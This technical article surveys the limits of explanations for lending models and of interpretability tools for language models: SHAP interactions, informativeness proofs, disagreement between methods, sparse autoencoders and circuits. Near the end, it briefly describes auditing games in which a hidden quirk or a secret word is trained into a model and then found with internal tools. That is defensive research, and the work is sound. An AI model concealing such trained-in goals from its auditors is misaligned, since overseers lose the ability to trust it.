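For the night-time applicant with a new phone, the index is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 under the exactly-one rule and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 under the additive model. The index therefore distinguishes two models that have identical SHAP values for this applicant.

When there are more factors, the analyst repeats the calculation with different sets of the other factors already known, and takes a weighted average. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a range of such indices, from the ordinary Shapley value, which gives values only for single factors, to the full decomposition, which gives values for every group of factors. If the factors are independent yes-or-no facts, the full decomposition of a single case is enough to reconstruct the model's score for every other case. But with 20 such facts it has 1,048,576 terms, exactly as many as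 there are possible applicants, so it is no shorter than a table of all their scores.

When an analyst measures effects only up to pairs, the joint effect of three factors can be divided among the pairs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score that is 1 when an odd number of three facts hold. No single fact or pair has any effect, and the triple has an effect of 0.5 in size. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair a value of 0.25 in size. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair zero when it also reports triples, but 1/6 in size when it stops at pairs. An analyst who sees only pair values therefore cannot tell real pair effects from shares of a triple's effect.

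Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each factor three numbers instead: one for what it adds in every context, one for what overlaps with other factors and one for what appears only in combination. In their example each fact gets 0, 0 and 0.5, which correctly shows that the facts work only in combination. However, a factor's three numbers alone do not show which other factors it combines with.

For the tree ensembles that many lenders use, computing interactions is no longer the main obstacle. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for computing the exact index of any chosen group in one pass over the trees. Factors can interact in a tree only if they occur on the same path from the first question to an end point. If a model has 500 trees with at most six questions on any path, no interaction involves more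 than six factors. Even so, 20 factors can form 60,439 groups of two to six.

### Searching for the few that matter

Language models pose a harder problem, because each word of a text can count as a factor and one text may have hundreds. Older interaction methods examine every group of inputs up to a chosen size and become impractical at around 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter (sparsity). It hides different sets of words and records how the model's output changes. It chooses these sets using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy lines. The pattern of changes then identifies the influential groups without a search through all of them.

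In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-factor methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive values, while SPEX identifies them as working as a pair. SPEX was also tested on questions about encyclopedia articles, where people had already marked the sentences needed for each answer. One text had 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked the three marked ones as the most important of 341,376 possible triples. Across three datasets, its results reproduced the models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than single-factor methods did.

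With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten by using the fact that strong interactions tend to come with strong interactions among subsets of the same inputs. Removing one input from a leading group left another leading group more than 80 per cent of the time. Tree ensembles learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains one to imitate how the language model responds when words are hidden, then extracts the interactions from the trees. In two tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the full result.

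Thies and colleagues followed with ProxySHAP, which had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including tables of the kind lenders use, and also works with more than 1,000 inputs. It approximates the model with trees and can correct their errors with extra calculations. But the correction's possible error grows steeply with the size of the group of inputs, roughly in proportion to the total number of inputs for pairs and to its square for triples. They recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 inputs, so users of larger models mostly have to rely on the uncorrected approximation.

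All these searches depend on the model having a suitable structure, and some evidence suggests that it often does. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions in the language models it examined were close to zero. But Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. If a decision depends slightly on each of thousands of groups of factors, no short list of groups can explain it. Simulations by Butler and colleagues also show that tree-based imitation works less well when a few large interactions occur without smaller ones beneath them.

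The sparsity of interactions also affects how hard it is to find an explanation that guarantees a decision. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study the smallest set of factors that, when held fixed, guarantees a decision however the others vary within a given range. In a purely additive network, one can calculate separately how far each factor could push the output against the decision, and fix those that could push it furthest. With interactions, a factor's effect depends on which others are free to vary. Refaeli and colleagues prove that even when every interaction involves only a small, fixed number of factors, finding the smallest set is as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network. The problem becomes manageable if the interacting groups are few and overlap little.

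### An interaction with no name

Suppose the lender's analysts have found the interaction between time of day and phone age and measured it at 0.5. They know exactly how the model uses these two facts, but they still have no idea why people who apply at night on new phones, or by day on old ones, would be bad risks.

There may be more than one reason for a joint effect. Fraudsters might apply at night from newly bought phones, while a shop that recruits high-risk applicants might submit their applications by day from an old handset. The decomposition would combine these two unrelated patterns into one term because both involve phone age and time of day.

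Whether something counts as an interaction also depends on how the builders recorded the facts. If a model receives debt and income separately, it may need an interaction to compare them. If the builders supply the ratio of debt to income, the same pattern becomes a single effect. They could also add a factor that is 1 when exactly one of the two phone-and-hour facts holds, and the interaction would disappear from the decomposition. Lenders can make sense of the debt ratio because they know why large debts strain a small income. Giving the phone-and-hour combination its own column and label would not tell them why it predicts the outcome.

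The researchers who build these tools acknowledge part of the difficulty. Butler and colleagues write that interactions are harder for people to understand than single attributions, and Kang and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. One of Kang's own examples shows how quickly interpretation begins. In the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley to save five people. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a version in which the trolley is already heading away from the five, so there is no need to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time.

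SHAP gave the largest negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have fitted the original puzzle too closely. That is a sensible guess, and rewriting the story with a runaway cart and a switch could test it. The interaction would be just as strong if the guess were wrong.

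## What an explanation of one decision can and cannot show

An analyst at a bank can run a model thousands of times to look for interactions, but a refused applicant usually gets one decision and, at best, one explanation of it. They will want to use that explanation to work out, for example, whether a higher income would help or whether similar people get the same treatment. The night-time applicant could not do this, because two different models would have produced the same SHAP values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how far an explanation narrows down the models that could have made a decision. Its proof about SHAP and deep trees, mentioned earlier, is part of the answer.

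### Narrowing down the possible models

Before applying, people may have some idea of what kind of model the lender uses. For example, they might think it is a decision tree with at most three questions on any path, or a model whose score changes without jumps. The starting set is all the models that fit this description. Once applicants learn their score, they can rule out every model that would have given them a different one. The explanation then lets them rule out any remaining model that would have led to a different explanation.

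An explanation is trivial if it rules out nothing beyond what the score already rules out. A plausible reason that someone invents without looking at the model is trivial. So is an explanation that only repeats the score, even though it is perfectly faithful.

An explanation can rule out a few models and still show little about the one in use. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the score changes as each factor moves slightly away from the applicant's value. In a decision tree, the score is constant between cuts, so the gradient is zero for almost every applicant. Learning that it is zero rules out only trees with a cut at exactly the applicant's values, so the applicant still knows almost nothing about how the tree treats anyone else.

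Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether the explanation leaves a less complex set of models than the score alone did. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random noise. Imagine drawing *n* people at random and tossing a coin for each, with heads counting as +1 and tails as −1. Then search the set for the model whose scores, which lie between −1 and 1, best match the tosses. The complexity is the average quality of the best match over many repetitions:

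R = average of the largest (1/n) × [σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + … + σₙf(xₙ)]

Here σᵢ is the toss for person *i*, f(xᵢ) is that person's score, and the search runs over all models *f* in the set. A set with only one model cannot adapt to the tosses, so its matches and mismatches cancel out and its complexity is zero. A set that can match any sequence of tosses perfectly has a complexity of 1. An explanation is informative if it lowers the set's complexity, which means there is less freedom in how the remaining models can score other people.

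### A straight line with tiny wiggles

If the applicant knows that the risk score is a straight-line function of income, the score and the gradient together determine the model, so no explanation could be more informative than the gradient.

The result changes if the line may have tiny wiggles. Let *x* be monthly income in thousands, and take two possible models:

risk A = 0.8 − 0.1x

risk B = 0.8 − 0.1x + 0.001 × sin(1000(x − 4))

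The two scores never differ by more than 0.001, and someone with an income of 4,000 gets 0.4 from both. But the gradient at 4,000 is −0.1 for model A and +0.9 for model B. Model B's score rises only for about the next 1.5 of income before it falls again, yet someone given its gradient would conclude that earning more raises the risk steeply. At 5,000, both models give a risk of about 0.3. The gradient is faithful in both cases, but in model B it describes the wiggle rather than the underlying line.

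The proof uses the same trick. For any result of the coin tosses, consider the best-matching model among those that give the applicant the right score. If its gradient differs from the reported one, we can bend the model around the applicant until the gradients agree, with a bend so small that it affects none of the *n* people drawn. The altered model fits the explanation and matches the tosses as well as before. Since this works for any tosses, the explanation does not reduce the complexity at all. Günther and colleagues prove this for lines with wiggles and for the set of all differentiable functions, and they obtain the same result for the set of all polynomials.

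Limiting how steep the model can be does not solve the problem, because the gradient can still change sharply over a short distance. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. Suppose the gradient is −0.1 per thousand of income and can change by at most 0.02 with each further thousand. The applicant can then predict a risk of 0.3 at an income of 5,000 to within 0.01, but a risk of 0.1 at 7,000 only to within 0.09.

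### Explanations that cover more ground

Like a gradient, an applicant's SHAP values can fail to constrain how the model scores other people, even though SHAP uses the model's output for many people. Apart from the overall average, the averages it uses involve only cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the *n* randomly drawn people at an end point so narrow that it covers nobody with exactly the applicant's income, age or any other value. The tree can then give these people any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

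The result holds even when the factors don't interact. Günther and colleagues prove it for models that add up a separate tree for each factor. For these models, SHAP correctly recovers what each factor contributes to the score, relative to its average contribution. But knowing that an income of exactly 4,200 adds 0.2 doesn't tell us what an income of 4,201 adds.

An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 4,000 and no late payments", that describes a region around the applicant in which most people get the same decision. Its coverage is the share of all people who satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those people who get the applicant's decision. An anchor with a precision of 100 per cent is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, if it covers more than a negligible share of people. An anchor with a precision of 95 per cent is not informative for such trees, because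 the exceptions could be anywhere in the region, including among the people most similar to the applicant.

Whether a counterfactual explanation is informative can also depend on whether the method finds the nearest case that gets the other decision. If it does, the applicant knows that every closer case gets the same decision as theirs, which is informative for deep trees and for all continuous or differentiable functions. Most programs stop at some nearby case with the other decision and guarantee nothing about the cases in between, so their counterfactuals are uninformative for these same sets of models.

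Both kinds of counterfactual are informative when the models are simple enough. A tree with at most *K* questions on any path has at most 2ᴷ end points. A tree that must fit the counterfactual as well as the applicant has one fewer end point for matching coin tosses. SHAP values and imperfect anchors are also informative for trees of limited depth.

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the score can change per unit of change in the factors. It makes a counterfactual more informative if the lender also reports the score of the changed case. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores above zero, the changed case scores 0.2, and the score can change by at most 0.1 per thousand of income. Then anyone who matches the changed case except for an income difference of less than 2,000 would also get the loan. Knowing only that the changed case would be approved is not enough to conclude this, because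 its score might be barely above zero.

A lender with a complicated model can instead attach a guarantee to the explanation itself, for example that the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount within a stated distance. For models with limited steepness, such a guarantee makes an otherwise uninformative gradient informative.

### Which way to move a factor

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the related result that a large family of attribution methods cannot guarantee better answers than random guessing to some questions people ask about models. One such question, about recourse, is whether raising a factor would improve or worsen the score. Another is whether the model reacts at all to small changes in something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

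The methods in question are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a comparison group. They are also linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each factor gets the attribution it would get if its part of the model stood alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a comparison case to the real one.

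A positive attribution for income does not show that earning more would raise an applicant's score. In an invented model that uses only income, an applicant earning 4,000 has an approval score of 0.6, and the average score is 0.4. By completeness, the attribution for income must be +0.2, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is the same whether the score rises or falls with income around 4,000, because the lender can adjust the scores of much richer and poorer people to keep the average at 0.4.

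The theorem extends this to any number of factors. It assumes that the comparison group includes people outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that a model can behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood while being made of joined linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. If a rule for interpreting attributions is guaranteed to identify 70 per cent of the cases in which raising a factor helps, the most it can guarantee to identify of the cases in which raising it hurts is 30 per cent. Guessing "helps" 70 per cent of the time, without using the attribution, would do as well.

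The theorem's guarantees are for the worst possible model, so it does not show that SHAP is usually misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and tested 20 cases per network. For each case, they varied one factor at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and compared the model's response with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

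Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient always detects whether a model reacts to sufficiently small changes. This is compatible with the result that gradients are uninformative, since the two proofs concern different questions. In model B, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of earning one more unit of currency but badly mispredicts the effect of earning another thousand.

*VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a more local attribution, because ordinary SHAP values depend on how the model behaves far from the case being explained. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model in which fixing one factor is enough to fix the prediction, yet that factor's SHAP value is zero. It also gives examples of continuous models with a Lipschitz bound whose SHAP values are misleading, so smoothness alone does not make the values safe to interpret.

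Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changing a factor by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the model has a suitable Lipschitz bound, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting such an effect with five randomly chosen changes, and no false alarms. Testing ten factors jointly takes about 20,000 runs.

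This formula does not apply to tree ensembles, because their scores jump at cuts, but an analyst with access to the model can find exactly how an applicant's score depends on one factor. An ensemble of 500 trees with 64 end points each contains 31,500 cuts. If only income varies, the score can change only at the cuts on income, so at most 31,501 runs will show the applicant's score at every possible income. A computer can do this quickly, and the analyst can then answer the applicant's question about income directly.

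### Disagreement, manipulation and auditing

Practitioners had noticed problems with explanations before these proofs appeared. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

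Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near a case. On a dataset with only seven factors about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in partly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 factors. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them, 86 per cent of the answers were either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or "I don't know".

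Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods all approximate the model near the case being explained, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods also answer the user's question correctly, and two methods can both miss the same thing. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so better training cannot remove every conflict.

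The discussion so far has assumed that whoever provides the explanation is honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider cases where the provider and the recipient have opposed interests, as a lender and a refused applicant may. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Slack and colleagues (2020), among others, have shown that the owner of a model that discriminates can make its explanations look harmless.

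Explanations are difficult to check without access to the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) imagine an auditor who receives only a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model there. To check the rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If the region covers one person in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten such cases. Halving the share of people in the smallest region roughly doubles the sample the auditor needs.

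These regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple model with *d* factors for which any linear explanation of certain cases either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases. With 20 factors, that is less than one case in a billion. They built the model as a worst case, and they think that anchors for tables with few factors can still be checked. Their result does not cover SHAP, whose values do not come with a region.

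Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. More access would also help against manipulation. The 2026 review reports a proof that providers can disguise unfair models, even when everyone can see the predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

### How large the set of possible models is

The pessimistic results depend on allowing a very large set of models. No lender uses trees of unlimited depth, and a risk score that rose and fell many times as an input increased would be unusual. If the realistic set is much smaller, the explanations may be informative.

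The set, however, represents what the recipient can take for granted, which may be much less than the lender knows. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) concede that a bank is unlikely to use a bizarre model, but point out that an applicant cannot rely on this. Lenders could partly address this problem by publishing the limits on their models, such as the maximum depth of the trees or the direction of each factor's effect.

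Even then, the explanation may reveal little. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces complexity at all. Their proof for SHAP and shallow trees works because subtracting all the SHAP values from the applicant's score gives the average score of all applicants, which the lender could have published in one line. SHAP may reveal more, but the proof does not show that it does.

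SHAP is also informative when every combination of values can occur and the model is constant within the cells of a known grid, as in a scorecard with published ranges. It can be uninformative when factors are correlated. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two factors always match and the recipient already knows the average score. Changing the model's output for combinations that nobody has then changes the SHAP values without affecting any real decision, so the values are uninformative.

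Another doubt is that the theorems cover every possible model, while a lender's model is fitted to real data and may behave much less erratically. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this, because SHAP did badly on networks trained in the ordinary way. But they did not test tree ensembles, which some lenders use for credit scoring. They also suspect that the gradient did better on tabular data because the networks had learned fairly simple rules there. How badly attributions mislead people about a typical credit model is therefore still an empirical question, which a lender can investigate by changing the factors and comparing the results with the attributions.

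### What complexity leaves out

Rademacher complexity is an odd measure of what a person learns. Suppose the lender gave an applicant the model's decisions on a thousand other specific cases. Among trees of unlimited depth, the list would be uninformative by this measure, as a single counterfactual is, because the trees can reproduce those thousand decisions and still match any coin tosses for new people. But if one of the cases described the applicant's situation next month, the list would contain exactly what they wanted to know. A perfect anchor is informative by the same measure even if it covers one person in a million and is no use to anyone else.

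Günther and colleagues say that their definition does not measure how much information an explanation contains, and they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The list of decisions suggests that informativeness is not always necessary. This objection helps counterfactuals more than attributions, because a counterfactual contains a fact about one other case that anyone with access to the model can check. A SHAP value may not describe any single comparison, and the night-time applicant's value of 0.25 did not.

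The measure also ignores how hard it is to reason about a model. An analyst who has the full code of an ensemble already knows which model it is, so no explanation can narrow the set of possible models further. But if the ensemble has 500 trees, the analyst might still find it useful to learn that late payments lowered a score more than any other factor. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve people's decisions. It proves that an ideal user who already has the factors and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because those two fully determine it. So any benefit must come from helping people who cannot work everything out for themselves, and only experiments with such people can measure it.

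### When one true counterfactual is enough

Many applicants want to know one thing that would get them the loan, rather than to reconstruct the model. A counterfactual provides this. Whether it is enough depends on what they have to do next.

In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the model will still approve her when she is two years older, even if her income has risen or she has saved slightly more than $14,000. The bank's counterfactual explanation guarantees none of this, because it covers only a 32-year-old with her present income and exactly $14,000 in the bank.

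If the applicant could move $10,000 from another account the same afternoon, she would need only the counterfactual. The same goes for someone who can correct an error in their file or ask for a smaller loan. People who need months or years to make the change need to know how the model decides a whole region of cases, and they need the lender to keep using the same model.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if the new decision holds throughout some region around the changed case, or if the same change would work for everyone in some region around the applicant. They propose that providers attach an "explanation card" describing that region. A sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. It states that the advice still holds for larger savings and regardless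 of housing or other loans, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in the applicant's job or number of dependants could also alter the decision.

An applicant would be unlikely to guess the condition about the checking account. The card lets an applicant act on the rule, but it does not explain why a checking account should matter to someone's chances of repaying a loan.

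A second card, for a model that predicts heart disease, shows the SHAP value for age in 50 similar patients and how much the model's prediction changes when only age varies. In one example, the SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, which suggested that an older patient would get a higher predicted risk, but the prediction fell when the researchers raised the patient's age and changed nothing else. The card reveals such conflicts by showing a wide band of possible changes, but the doctor then gets only a warning not to read the SHAP values as effects of age.

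Cards depend on the provider calculating the regions correctly and reporting them honestly. Applicants cannot verify a region themselves, just as they cannot verify an ordinary explanation, so someone with access to the model would have to check it.

The table lists what each type of explanation guarantees about the model if the provider has calculated it correctly. None of these explanations guarantees anything about why a pattern holds in the world.

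| Explanation | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The effect of a vanishingly small change in a factor | The effect of a change large enough to matter, unless curvature is limited |
| SHAP values | That they add up to the difference between this score and the average score | That raising a factor with a positive value raises the score, or that a factor with a value of zero has no effect |
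| Anchor with a precision of 1 | The same decision for everyone who satisfies the rule | That the rule covers many people, or anything about those outside it |
| Anchor with a lower precision | The same decision for the stated share of people who satisfy the rule | The decision for any particular person other than the applicant |
| Counterfactual found by a search | The other decision for exactly the changed case | The other decision if the applicant goes further or anything else changes |
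| Nearest counterfactual | The other decision for the changed case, and the original decision for every closer case | The decision for other cases at the same distance or beyond |
| Counterfactual with a region of stability | The other decision throughout the stated region | Anything outside the region, or that the region is large enough to be useful |

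## Analysing a network's internal parts and asking a language model for its reasons

All the explanations so far come from feeding cases into a model and recording its output. Someone who has a neural network's weights can also examine the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability, and they hope to find internal quantities that people recognise, so that "unit 412 was high" becomes something like "the applicant seems short of cash". Most of the evidence comes from language models, which some employers now use to screen job applicants. These models can also write out reasons for their decisions, which provides a second source of explanations.

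### More concepts than neurons

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does so by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern of values across many neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read off a concept, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's direction, adds the two results and treats a negative total as zero. If only the second concept is present, the neurons hold (−0.5, 0.87). The total is then 1 for the second concept and −0.5 for each of the other two, which the layer treats as zero.

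If the second and third concepts are both present, the neurons hold (−1, 0) and the readout for each of these concepts is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as few concepts are present at once. Looking at the first neuron alone reveals little because all three concepts affect it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds units

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the list of values *x* that one layer holds at each word. The autoencoder turns each list into a much longer list of activations *z*, nearly all of them zero, and uses these to rebuild the original:

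x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the directions *d* and the rule that computes the activations to make the rebuilding error small while using few directions at a time. Some versions penalise large activations, and others, known as TopK, keep only the *k* largest and set the rest to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 values.

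A recovered unit is one direction together with the rule for when it is active. Researchers call these units "features", although they are not inputs to the model. Training does not label them, so another language model usually reads passages in which a unit is active and writes a short description. To test the description, a model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the unit. Researchers can also change a unit's activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as the description implies. In early work on small language models, researchers found units for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

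### Names that fit too easily

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that scores well has found the right units. They made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some common and many rare. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

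They then trained autoencoders on real language models but restricted what these could learn. In one version, every direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on the naming test and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's output, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. These tests therefore barely distinguish a freely learned unit from one that stayed close to its random starting point. This does not show that the units are noise, because a direction that can turn by 37 degrees still has room to learn something.

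Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders can produce units with plausible names even when trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. This makes the units that nobody can name hard to count. The naming model writes a description for any unit it is given, so the count depends on how high a score the researcher requires for a description.

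### What a score of 99.96 per cent leaves out

The usual measure of an autoencoder's accuracy is the share of variation in the layer's values that it rebuilds. Delisle and Tan (2026) show how this measure can mislead in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many language models a few values are enormous, so most of the variation lies along a single direction. If that direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, an autoencoder that rebuilds it perfectly but misses a third of everything else still scores 99.67 per cent.

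Delisle and Tan's autoencoders scored 99.96 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside the main direction. They propose removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent for the other models they tried.

These are shares of variation in internal values, and a small missing part could greatly affect the output. To measure this effect, researchers replace the layer's real values with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the language model predicts text. The remedy reduced this drop in performance by up to 44 per cent. Someone defending a particular decision would want to know how much of it the named units account for, but neither measurement gives that share.

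### Different units from each training run

Autoencoders start from random values, which affect the units they find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only these starting values for an autoencoder with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The two versions shared 30 per cent of their units.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 units each on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and got a better result, with a unit reappearing on average in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most units reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable units harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

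Delisle and Tan seem to have found the opposite. They ranked units by how much damage their removal did, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 units picked at random. The two results are compatible because the problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Across all units, the more important ones were slightly more stable. Many different combinations of units can reconstruct the main direction, and removing one unit disrupts the whole combination. When the main direction was set aside, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred, depending on the model. But an analyst who used an ordinary autoencoder and reported only its most important units could easily be reporting units that arose by chance in one training run.

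Even the unstable units are not arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they cover much the same region of the layer's space in every run, though each autoencoder divides that region differently. Paulo and Belrose regard the units as a useful way to divide up what a layer represents, rather than a list of the concepts the model uses. Their conclusion is close to Revelle's view of psychological traits as convenient fictions.

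### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A single unit shows what a network represents at one point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that researchers study circuits to see how units work together across layers. A circuit is a set of internal parts and connections that is thought to produce a behaviour. Researchers look for one by switching off connections, or replacing the values they carry, and keeping the connections that the behaviour depends on.

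More than one circuit may pass this test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical rules, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several possible interpretations of a single circuit.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three small language models. To reach the answer "Scar" to one question, a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to the values they take when the question is only who the main character is, and one of the models then answered "Simba". The models switched to the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 such tests, and never did so when Yavuz changed 12 random neurons instead.

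This is good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answer. But Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group tipped the balance towards the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. An explanation that named either subset would describe its effect correctly, but would be wrong to imply that only that subset could have produced it.

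A second experiment shows how easily people could wrongly conclude that such a group stores facts. Setting 12 other neurons to zero lowered a model's confidence in its answers about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model's confidence depended on the 12 neurons being on, but there was no sign that they held anything about a particular city. When Yavuz gave them the values they take for a different country, nothing changed, because their values were nearly the same for every question.

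The explanation also depends on the analyst's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 for the circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence, using 15,840 combinations of settings that a competent analyst could defend. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, covering where in the network the computation happens and how widely it is spread. Two of these statements, chosen at random, differed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in the early layers, and the second most common in the late layers.

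Part of this disagreement arises because the settings produce circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, looking only at which layers did the computation, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random circuits of the same size was 38 per cent, so the method does find some real structure.

Having several circuits would matter less if they all did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits with different parts were interchangeable in function in the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Mahale applied their measures to the GPT-2 circuits and found that two circuits agreed on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance. Since the two studies used different models and varied different things, it is unclear which result is typical.

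### Where looking inside has helped

Internal analysis has worked well when researchers deliberately planted something in the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, report that internal tools have clearly helped in auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden quirk into a model and another tries to discover it. One successful strategy for finding a word that a model was trained to keep secret is to read which concepts are active just before the model replies and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation.

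Analysing a network's internal parts has also helped when researchers knew which concept to look for. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, traced biased hiring decisions to language models' internal representations of race and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that training meant to make models behave well shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and their representations of race and gender towards higher odds.

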